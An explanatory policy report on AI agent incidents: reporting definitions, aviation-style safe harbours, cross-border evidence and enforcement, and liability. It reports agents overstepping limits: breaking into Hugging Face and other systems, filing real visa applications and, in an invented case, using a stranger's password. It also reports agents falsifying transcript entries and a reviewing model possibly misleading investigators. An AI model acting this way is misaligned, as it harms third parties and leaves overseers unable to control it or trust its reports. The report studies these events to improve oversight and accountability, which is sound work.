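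The definition reaches episodes that would otherwise have no legal name. In one, an Anthropic model under test had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in this way, as Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. The definitions compare roughly like this:

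| Case | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" | US "control incident" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, under test | Disputed | No, according to state officials | Yes |
| German wiki, apparently on OpenAI's own tasks | Unclear, though OpenAI filed a report | No | Probably |
| Malicious code that a maintainer refused, under test | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
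| Visa applications, under test | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Booking agent, invented and in customer use | Arguable under the Code | No | Yes, unless an attacker instructed it |

The guidance also defines a "control near-miss", an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agent that pressed the maintainer did no harm, so its behavior might ordinarily be called a near miss, but under the guidance it was a control incident because the agent had already broken its limits. An agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment would have caused a control near-miss.

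"Significant" and "implicit" leave a lot to the operator's judgement. OpenAI could have concluded that the wiki posts were not significant, much as it concluded that they were not a security incident. The guidance is also voluntary. The agencies ask developers to meet their legal duties first and then share control incidents and near misses with two federal centres. The White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but no federal statute clearly backs the demand. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process.

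### Whether to require more reports

GovAI makes the fullest case for wider duties. Its September brief has seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
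6. Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would cover most of the cases in the table. The third responds to how little outsiders could examine at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident with the company's permission, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI also had them agree not to examine how well it had investigated and repaired the failure.

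Arnold and Llerena also criticize present laws for requiring a company to know that an incident involved deception or raised catastrophic risk before it must report, when the purpose of reporting is to find that out. If only mass casualties are reportable, a government learns little from the reports that it would not hear on the news.

The first objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. The number depends heavily on how the rule defines an incident. In the British tests, about 8% of runs included an unauthorised action against the outside world. At that rate, a developer running 100,000 similar tests a month would have to file about 8,200 reports. In Anthropic's first review, 6 of 141,006 runs included a break-in at a real organisation, which would mean about four reports a month for the same developer. The two reviews counted different things under different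 conditions, so neither rate is a forecast, but a rule covering every unauthorised action could produce more than a thousand times as many reports as one covering only break-ins.

Arnold and Llerena would accept slower, grouped reports for most events and keep urgent notices for the few that need them. That seems right for near misses, which are useful mostly for the patterns they reveal. It would also suit small developers, who might not be able to afford the logging and staff that detailed reports require.

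A second objection is commercial secrecy, since a useful report may reveal how a company tests its models, what an unreleased model can do, or an unrepaired flaw in somebody's software. Confidential reports with short public summaries would address much of this concern, and regulators already handle trade secrets. But other developers would learn less from reports that a government keeps confidential. For instance, every company that runs the same package server software would benefit from knowing about a flaw in it.

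Companies also fear that disclosing incidents will bring lawsuits and penalties, and they saw some evidence of this in 2026. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident, California's attorney general announced an investigation and the AI Office sent its questions. Both responses were reasonable, but a developer that had stayed silent about a similar break-in would have faced neither. Arnold and Llerena expect that under voluntary reporting, the most cooperative companies will continue to attract the most scrutiny. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would remove some of this disadvantage, but it would also give companies a stronger reason not to look for incidents in places such as old test runs, because they would have to report any they found.

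### Safe harbours and aviation's confidential reports

A safe harbour is meant to make searching worthwhile by reducing the penalties. Aviation has used a version of this since 1976. In 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too soon and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

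The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects such near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics in the United States. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, look for recurring hazards and send out alerts. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to ASRS within ten days, made an honest mistake and has had no violation in the past five years. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected.

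People have filed more than two million reports, which is good evidence that professionals will admit mistakes when the terms are clear and the recipient cannot punish them. The number of reports is weaker evidence that such a system makes flying safer, since many other things improved over the same decades. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a mistake is.

Several features of ASRS would not carry over to AI developers easily:

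- **Who reports.** A pilot protects a personal licence. A developer is a company with lawyers, and it may choose its words, or its cases, to get the most protection. Letting individual engineers report confidentially would be closer to the aviation model.
- **Anonymity.** Removing the name hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands. It would hardly hide which of a handful of developers had hundreds of agents cooperating through a package server.
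- **The recipient.** NASA does not regulate airlines. In the EU, the AI Office would both receive the confession and impose the fine. NIST is closer to NASA's position, though it shares the collection of voluntary reports with the National Security Agency.
- **Noticing.** A pilot who descends too soon usually finds out. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare break-in for 54 days, and no promise of leniency would have produced a report in that time.

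A safe harbour for AI would therefore work best for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate and the lessons are mostly technical. Actual break-ins are like aviation accidents, which ASRS leaves to mandatory reports and independent investigators. A developer could still get a smaller fine for reporting a break-in quickly, but this should not reduce what the hotel group can claim for its lost reservations or excuse the developer from warning the group.

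Protection for reporting incidents also ends at the border. If the Californian developer reported a near miss to an American agency under a promise of leniency, that promise would not bind the AI Office or Brazil's data protection agency. The developer's lawyers would probably advise it to write the American report as if all three authorities would read it.

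## Getting evidence and enforcing orders across borders

An investigator's power to demand evidence usually ends at the border. Brazilian police can seize the hotel group's server, but most of the records needed to explain the damage are in the Netherlands, Ireland and California. The companies there may delete those records before anyone asks for them.

### What an investigator needs and how it disappears

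To work out what the booking agent did and why, an investigator would want at least six kinds of record:

| Record | What it shows | Who holds it | How it gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace | Each action, in order | Travel firm | The firm keeps only a sample, or deletes it after a month |
| Prompts and instructions | What the firm and the customer told the agent | Travel firm, and the developer for a time | An engineer rewrites them during the repair |
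| Model version | Whether the same model would do it again | Developer | The developer updates or retires the model |
| Permissions | Which actions went beyond the limits | Travel firm | The system stores only the current settings |
| Alert history | Who knew what, and when | Travel firm and developer | Staff close alerts without writing down why |
| Server log | What changed in the database | Hotel group | New entries overwrite old ones, or staff rebuild the machine |

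The model is the hardest evidence to preserve. An agent's behaviour depends on the exact model and its instructions, and partly on chance, so an investigator may need to run the same version many times to see how often it repeats a mistake. But a company has good reason to take a dangerous model out of use. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, so the outside investigators could not question it.

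The investigators' other evidence was also incomplete. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Most were missing a small part of the activity, and an unknown share seemed to stop early. Roughly 7% contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified, although every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI recovered exact times for only 20 of them. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced its package server with an empty one. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, left out the prompt it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

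A firm can make later tampering with its logs detectable by using a *hash chain*. Its software computes a short fingerprint of each log entry from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the firm sends the latest fingerprint to its auditor every hour, an investigator can recompute the chain and compare it with the auditor's copies. A hash chain does not reveal entries that were false from the start, as in the OpenAI transcripts. To catch those, the investigator needs a second record that the agent could not write to, such as the hotel's server log.

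### How long the law requires companies to keep logs

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum will not apply before December 2027, and then only to high-risk systems. Several other rules already apply:

| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Documentation of serious incidents | 5 years |
| Brazil's internet law of 2014 | Online services run for profit | Time and internet address of each visit | 6 months |
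| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | 6 months |
| India's 2022 cybersecurity directions | Companies and online service providers | Logs of their computer systems | 180 days |
| Payment card industry standard (a contract term, not a law) | Firms that handle card data | Logs of access to card systems | 12 months |

Governments wrote the logging laws mainly to trace people through their internet addresses. The Brazilian rule might help police show that an address in Dublin contacted the hotel's booking site at 09:06. None of the rules clearly requires the travel firm to keep the agent's reasoning, its instructions or the full list of its tool calls.

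However, the GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them. Once the travel firm knows about the damage in Brazil, it can justify keeping the trace as evidence for a legal claim. It would have more trouble justifying keeping a year of every customer's sessions in case it discovers an incident later. A law specifying which data to preserve, as GovAI recommends for developers, would settle that question for them, and a similar law could do the same for deployers.

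### Four ways to get records from another country

**Mutual legal assistance** is the traditional method, in which one state asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case, usually under a treaty. Brazil's justice ministry would send a translated request describing the suspected crime. A prosecutor in the other country would check it against local law, obtain a court order if necessary and return the records through the same channel. A state can refuse, for example because the conduct is not a crime there. The process protects people in both countries but is slow. A review group that President Obama appointed found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average, which is longer than most of the retention periods in the table.

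The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, deals with part of this delay. Its roughly 80 parties include Brazil, the Netherlands and the United States. Each runs a 24-hour contact point and can ask another party to preserve records for at least 60 days while it prepares the full request. Each party must also be able to order a person on its territory to hand over data in that person's "possession or control". Ireland signed the convention in 2002 but had still not ratified it in 2025, which is a problem because much of Europe's data is stored in Dublin.

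**CLOUD Act agreements** let foreign police send orders directly to American companies without going through the American government. Congress authorized these agreements in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which also requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it. Congress passed the act before the Supreme Court could decide a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin and refused to give to American prosecutors. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, but Brazil does not.

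Even Australia could hardly have used its agreement to get OpenAI's logs of the Medicare break-in. The agreement covers data that providers hold for their users, but these logs were OpenAI's records of its own test. Orders under it also may not target American persons, including companies, and the Australian police had no investigation open.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It lets a court or prosecutor in one country send an order directly to a service provider in another. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, the provider must produce the data within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency, and an authority can order it to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30 more. The orders cover subscriber details, internet addresses, traffic data and content, but only data the provider already holds when the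 order arrives (Bird & Bird's *e–Evidence Regulation*). Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) adds that the storage location is not decisive and that a provider can face a penalty of up to 2% of worldwide turnover.

Providers outside the EU that offer services there must name a representative or establishment to receive the orders (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*). But Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other member states. Shortly before the start date, Conventus Law found that many countries had not yet designated the authorities the system depends on.

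Brazil cannot issue these orders, and the regulation does not let a Dutch prosecutor issue one merely to answer a Brazilian request. A German prosecutor investigating the exposure of German guests' passports could use one, but would normally have to send it to the company that controls the data, not the cloud host that stores it. The regulation covers communication services, domain registries and online services that store data for their users, so a travel firm may fall outside it. The prosecutor might then need an exception to approach the host in Dublin.

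All four methods depend on a criminal case, and there may not be one. Brazil's hacking offence requires intent, and nobody intended the booking agent to break in. Police can still open a case, because at first they cannot know whether a person directed the agent. Once the trace shows that nobody did, their grounds for demanding more records weaken, although the records would still help prevent a repeat. The hotel group has one strong alternative in the United States that does not require a crime. A federal statute, section 1782, lets a party to a foreign lawsuit ask an American court to order a company there to produce evidence.

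### Laws that forbid a company to hand records over

A company that obeys a foreign order may break its own country's law. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a demand for personal data from a foreign court or authority is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual assistance treaty. The company may still send the data if it has another ground under the GDPR's transfer rules, but it can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover if it gets this wrong. The restriction covers only personal data, so the travel firm could remove the names and send Brazil the times, tool calls and model version.

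Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is stricter. It bars organisations in China from giving foreign courts or law enforcement agencies any data stored in China, personal or not, without official approval. If the travel firm had run its agent in Shanghai, it would have needed approval to hand over even a list of tool calls with no names in it. The firm may have chosen its server region to save money, but that choice would then determine whether Brazil could ever see the evidence.

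### One request from Brazil

Suppose the hotel group goes to the police after the booking agent's break-in. With plausible but invented dates, the request might go like this:

1. **Day 2.** The hotel group gives the police its server log and the travel firm's warning, including the trace number.
2. **Day 5.** Brazil's contact point under the Budapest Convention asks its Dutch and American counterparts to freeze the records. The travel firm has to keep its trace. The developer, which deletes prompts after 30 days, has to keep the ones from this session.
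3. **Day 40.** Brazil sends full requests to the Netherlands under the convention and to the United States under a treaty between the two countries.
4. **Month 4.** A Dutch prosecutor orders the firm to produce the trace. The servers are in Dublin, but the firm controls the data from Amsterdam, so the prosecutor can order the firm itself to retrieve them. The Dutch authorities pass the trace to Brazil under the treaty, which avoids the problem with Article 48.
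5. **Month 10.** An American court approves the other request, and the developer hands over the prompts and the model's responses.

If Brazil had sent only the full request on day 40, the developer would already have deleted its records on day 30. The Brazilian police still have only text. They cannot rerun the model to see whether it would use a stranger's password again, and by month 10 the developer may have retired that version. They also have nothing from the rented machines in Dublin. Getting that data would take a separate request to Ireland, and the cloud host probably reused the machines within hours.

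The travel firm could instead send the trace voluntarily on day 3, since the GDPR allows transfers that are necessary for a legal claim. That would save months, but the firm would be choosing which evidence of its own agent's misconduct to send. Police who accept a voluntary copy should still have the original frozen so they can compare the two.

### How aviation decides who investigates

Aircraft accidents also involve several countries, and Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets out each one's role. The *state of occurrence*, where the accident happened, leads the investigation. Four other states may each appoint an accredited representative: those where the aircraft is registered, where its operator is based, where it was designed, and where it was manufactured. Representatives can visit the scene, examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and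 comment on the draft report. Countries whose citizens died can send an expert with fewer rights.

The lead state can delegate an inquiry to another state. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the inquiry to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The lead state can also use another country's expertise. Ethiopia led the inquiry into the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX and sent the flight recorders to France, where investigators extracted the data. The United States took part as the state of design and manufacture. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the American investigators complained that it left out their latest comments and published those comments on their own. The two countries had seen the same evidence but did not reach agreement.

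Applied to the booking agent, the roles would fall roughly like this:

| Role under Annex 13 | Nearest equivalent | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of occurrence | Country of the damaged system | Brazil |
| State of the operator | Deployer's country | Netherlands |
| State of design | Developer's country | United States |
| State of manufacture | Country of the firm that built the agent from the model | Netherlands |
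| State of registry | None | None |
| State whose citizens died | Countries where exposed guests live | Germany and others |
| State that supplies information or facilities on request | Hosting country | Ireland |

The biggest difference is where the evidence ends up. A crashed aircraft's flight recorders are in the wreckage, so the country leading the inquiry usually has them. Here, the damage is in Brazil but the recordings are abroad. Brazil would lead the inquiry with less evidence than any of the countries it invited, and would depend on evidence-sharing that no AI treaty requires.

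Every airliner has a registration mark that identifies one state, but AI agents have no such registry, and an agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh may have no known operator. The place of occurrence is also less certain. If an agent damages forty hotels in twelve countries, all twelve could claim the lead, and so could the United States if the Brazilian hotel rents its database in Virginia. Governments could settle these cases by rule, perhaps by giving the lead to the deployer's country when the harm is spread across many places. That would put the inquiry near the evidence, but the government leading it might want to protect its own company.

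Annex 13 aviation investigators look for causes to prevent accidents, and separate proceedings deal with fault. Most countries have no equivalent body for AI, so the officials who ask a developer for evidence are often the ones who can fine it. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation.

### Six days at OpenAI

Without such a body, the Hugging Face inquiry depended on OpenAI inviting outsiders in. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research study how the agents had behaved.

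They worked at OpenAI for six days in total. The company first offered two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August to see more data. They could read the agents' logs only in its offices, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports. In July, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder. The access it got in August was much narrower:

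| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers "in some depth" |
| Searches of the training data | None, because how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days |

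OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, except a general account of the scope and terms. It let them print only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. In return, they could say whether anything important was missing, and they reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

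Wijk and colleagues needed that access because nobody could read so much text in six days. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, mainly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. With more time, people could have checked more of its work, though probably not most of it.

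Critics mainly objected to the inquiry's scope. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said it covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part, because it excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI called the work an important precedent for the industry. The investigators largely agreed, and praised staff for answering questions and supplying data.

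A practical argument for accepting such terms is that a company with no duty to admit investigators might refuse them next time. Wijk and colleagues say this concern influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. The concern is a fair reason for invited investigators to be tactful, but it is also the strongest reason for wanting an investigator who does not need the company's permission.

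Governments have begun to use such powers. According to Mondaq, the EU's AI Office can send binding requests for information, and when a company has built an AI system on its own model, the office can also inspect premises and interview people. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question staff under oath, but only about matters relevant to the case.

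### Assessors who work inside the companies

In the autumn both companies agreed to give outsiders access before any incident occurred. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would get employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

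On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, according to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose that it declined. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

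These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, no assessor can see the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

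Internal messages would matter a great deal after an incident because they could show an outsider what each team at OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in and did not pass on. Anthropic's arrangement has a different limit. METR cannot see customer data, so it could examine an agent that broke out of a test but not the booking agent's session with a German customer. Neither company's assessors answer to the authorities of the country where the harm occurred, so Brazil would learn only what those assessors published.

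### Can one country order an agent stopped everywhere?

Courts have faced a similar question about search results and social media posts, and have given different answers.

The French data protection authority fined Google €100,000 for removing links about people only from its European sites. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal across the EU but not worldwide. It added that EU law does not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. A week later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the court held that EU law on online services does not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal of a post, within the limits of international law. The two rulings leave the decision to order worldwide removal largely to national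 courts.

In *Google v Equustek* (2017), a Canadian company had won orders against a former distributor that was selling copies of its product, but the distributor left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide, because removing them only in Canada would not have stopped the harm. Google had done nothing wrong, but it could make the order effective. A court could use the same reasoning to order a developer to cut off an agent whose operator nobody can find.

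Google then went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. The Canadian courts kept the order in force, since nothing in American law required Google to list the websites. A Californian developer that received a Brazilian order could also ask a court at home to block its enforcement there. Brazil would then have to rely on whatever the developer had in Brazil. In 2024 its Supreme Court suspended the social network X nationwide for over a month and took money from the Brazilian accounts of X and the satellite company Starlink to pay X's fines. Such measures would have little effect on a travel firm with no office, money or customers in Brazil.

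A worldwide order is easier to justify for an agent than for a search result. Google can show different results in different countries, so an order limited to one country protects people there fairly well. But blocking an agent's Brazilian users would not protect a Brazilian hotel from a copy of the agent running in Singapore for a German customer. A worldwide order might also stop an agent that is lawful and useful elsewhere, and if every country could issue one, the strictest country would decide for all. A court could avoid much of this conflict by ordering the firm to keep its agent out of Brazilian systems wherever the agent runs. That order would reach conduct abroad, but only to prevent harm in Brazil. The firm would need a reliable way to tell which systems are Brazilian.

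The EU AI Act's enforcement powers cover only AI systems and models on the EU market, so a recall in the Netherlands would not by itself stop the travel firm from serving customers in Asia. Within that market, national authorities can order a company to correct an AI system that presents a risk, withdraw it from sale or recall it, which for software can mean disabling it for the businesses that use it. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must follow it. The Commission can also have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

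Privacy law may reach further, because the GDPR applies to an EU company's use of personal data wherever its servers are. The Dutch data protection authority could therefore ban the travel firm from processing personal data with its agent, including in Singapore. That would largely stop the agent, which can do little booking without travelers' names. A ban on a foreign company usually has a narrower effect. When Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks and kept it running elsewhere.

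The deployer's country and the developer's country can do the most in practice, because the people who would have to obey an order are there. The United States has the widest reach, since nearly every product in Staufer and colleagues' index runs on a model from a Californian company. A proposed American law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a way to shut down dangerous models, according to the Indian Express. Other countries would benefit from such a shutdown but could not order it, and it would also cut off customers abroad who had done nothing wrong. It would not stop an agent that runs on an open-weight model on a home computer, which a court could stop only after finding the person running it.

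## Who is responsible for the harm

Cutting off the booking agent does not repay the hotel group. Suppose the group spent 200,000 euros rebuilding its reservations table and lost another 300,000 on rooms it sold twice or left empty. To recover that money, it has to identify the party behind the agent, find a duty that party broke, show that the breach caused the loss, choose a court, work out which country's law applies, and collect. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper based partly on interviews with AI companies, lists liability and cross-border disputes among the unsettled questions.

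### Identifying the party behind the agent

This step is easy in the example, because the travel firm wrote to the hotel group and the trace number in its message matches the hotel's log. Arbel and colleagues call this link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity, and describe an invented case in which it cannot be established. Seventeen copies of a household's AI assistant try to speed up the home internet connection, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent calling itself a build of Claude approved the route, but nobody admits to running it.

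The hotel group can also consider claims against parties other than the travel firm, such as the Californian developer that trained the model. A claim against the German customer would almost certainly fail, because he asked only for a room and had no way of knowing about the login. A court may reduce the group's compensation because its own staff or contractor left the maintenance password on a public page.

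### Four kinds of claim

The hotel group has no contract with the developer, but it may have one with the travel firm if the firm accepted terms for using the booking interface. Such terms often forbid entering other parts of the system. If these did, the group could sue the firm for breach without proving carelessness. The terms might also specify which court would hear the case and which law would apply.

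The contract between the travel firm and the developer affects who ultimately bears the loss. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a court orders the travel firm to pay the hotel group 375,000 euros, after deducting a quarter for the exposed password. If the firm paid the developer 40,000 euros a year, it could recover at most that amount under such a clause, even if the model was the main cause of the harm. The limit does not bind the hotel group, which never agreed to it.

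To prove negligence, the group would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care and fell short of it. The firm could have restricted the agent to logins it had issued, which would have cost little. The firm might reply that nobody could have expected a booking agent to pick up a stranger's password, but that reply became much weaker after the incidents of 2026. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares AI developers to a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked, not meaning the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

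Claimants often use a broken safety rule as evidence of carelessness, but the EU AI Act has few such rules that apply to this agent. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that only model providers must address the risk of misuse, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. California courts also generally refuse to award compensation for negligence when the loss is purely financial, so the group would have to argue in those courts that overwriting its data damaged its property.

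**Agency.** An employer is liable for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. If the same rule covered AI agents, the hotel group would not need to show that the travel firm was at fault. But the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not a legal agent, so the group would have to persuade a court to extend the rule.

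A company cannot easily escape responsibility by arguing that its AI system is responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

Under product liability, the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even if the manufacturer took care. This avoids the argument about what the travel firm should have foreseen, but EU law limits who can claim and for what.

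### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. It does not mention software, and lawyers have long argued over whether software counts as a product. The new directive covers software and AI systems, whether customers download them or use them online, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

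An agent that the travel firm launched in 2025 would come under the old rules until the firm changed it substantially, because a substantial change counts as a new release. The firm would then be the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer would be the manufacturer of a component. If a fault in the model made the agent defective, an injured person could claim full compensation from either company.

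The hotel group cannot claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive also excludes property that people use only for work, and it does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. The exposed guests are individuals, but they have lost privacy and their own data is intact, so the directive would compensate hardly anyone in the booking example.

It would help if the agent had instead deleted family photos from the German customer's laptop, because the directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for work. The customer's case would go like this:

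1. He presents enough facts to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the travel firm to disclose relevant evidence, such as the trace, while protecting trade secrets.
2. If the firm does not disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court does the same if the agent obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court presumes the rest.
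4. The firm can try to rebut each presumption.

A company can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Developers of AI agents will probably rely on this defence often, because new behaviour tends to surprise them. Member states can abolish this defence.

### Showing what caused the damage

The hotel group cannot rely on any of these presumptions, but it can link the travel firm to the damage fairly easily. If the firm had limited the agent to its own logins, the agent could not have got in.

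The developer's contribution is harder to show, because the same model might behave well on the next run. Suppose an expert repeats the task 1,000 times with each release, and the agent uses the hotel's login in 30 runs with the newer release but only 10 with the previous one, which the developer could have kept offering. About 20 of every 30 break-ins would not have happened with the older release, so there is a two-thirds chance that the newer release caused this one, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If the older release had used the login in 20 runs, the chance would be one-third and the claim would fail. Some American courts have reasoned this way about chemicals that make a disease more common. The method requires a working copy of the model, which the developer may already have retired.

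In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants, including companies, with negligence claims. If a claimant proved that the defendant was at fault and that the AI's output caused the damage, the court could under certain conditions presume that the fault had led to the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hotel group might have gained little from it, since a Dutch court would probably apply Brazilian law, including its presumptions, to the group's claim.

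Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, connects this law with the first suit over the Hugging Face break-in. AB 316 would still allow the developer to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that its model did not cause it, or that the hotel group was partly to blame.

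### Choosing the court and finding the law

The Brussels I Regulation decides which EU courts can hear a civil case. Anyone can sue a company in the member state where it is based, so the hotel group can sue the travel firm in the Netherlands. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2005 that a court in the defendant's home country cannot turn a case away just because a court outside the EU would be more convenient. It may pause the case if a foreign court is already hearing it.

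Under the Rome II Regulation, the Dutch court applies the law of the country where the damage occurs to most cases of accidental harm, even if that country is outside the EU. The judge in Amsterdam would therefore apply Brazilian law, probably with the help of experts. This could help the hotel group, because Brazil's Civil Code imposes liability without fault where an activity by its nature creates risks for others. The judge would have to decide whether running an AI agent is such an activity.

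A hotel in Lisbon would have more options than one in Rio:

| | Hotel in Lisbon | Hotel in Rio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it can sue the Dutch firm | Netherlands or Portugal | Netherlands, or Brazil under Brazil's own rules |
| Law that a Dutch court would apply | Portuguese | Brazilian |
| Value of a home judgment in the Netherlands | Directly enforceable | The hotel must bring a new Dutch case |
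| Where it can sue the Californian developer | California, or Portugal if Portugal's own rules allow | California, or Brazil if Brazil's own rules allow |

If the Rio hotel rented its database in Virginia, the parties could argue about whether the damage occurred there or in Brazil. Rome II lets a judge choose the law of a country with a manifestly closer connection to the case, which would probably be Brazil.

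The guests have a separate claim. Rome II does not cover breaches of privacy, but the GDPR gives people a right to compensation, and guests who live in Brazil can claim it in Dutch courts. They would have to prove actual harm, though even minor harm counts. The firm would dispute that it was a controller of their data. If 3,000 guests each won 100 euros, the firm would owe them 300,000 euros, nearly as much as it owed the hotel group.

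### Collecting the money

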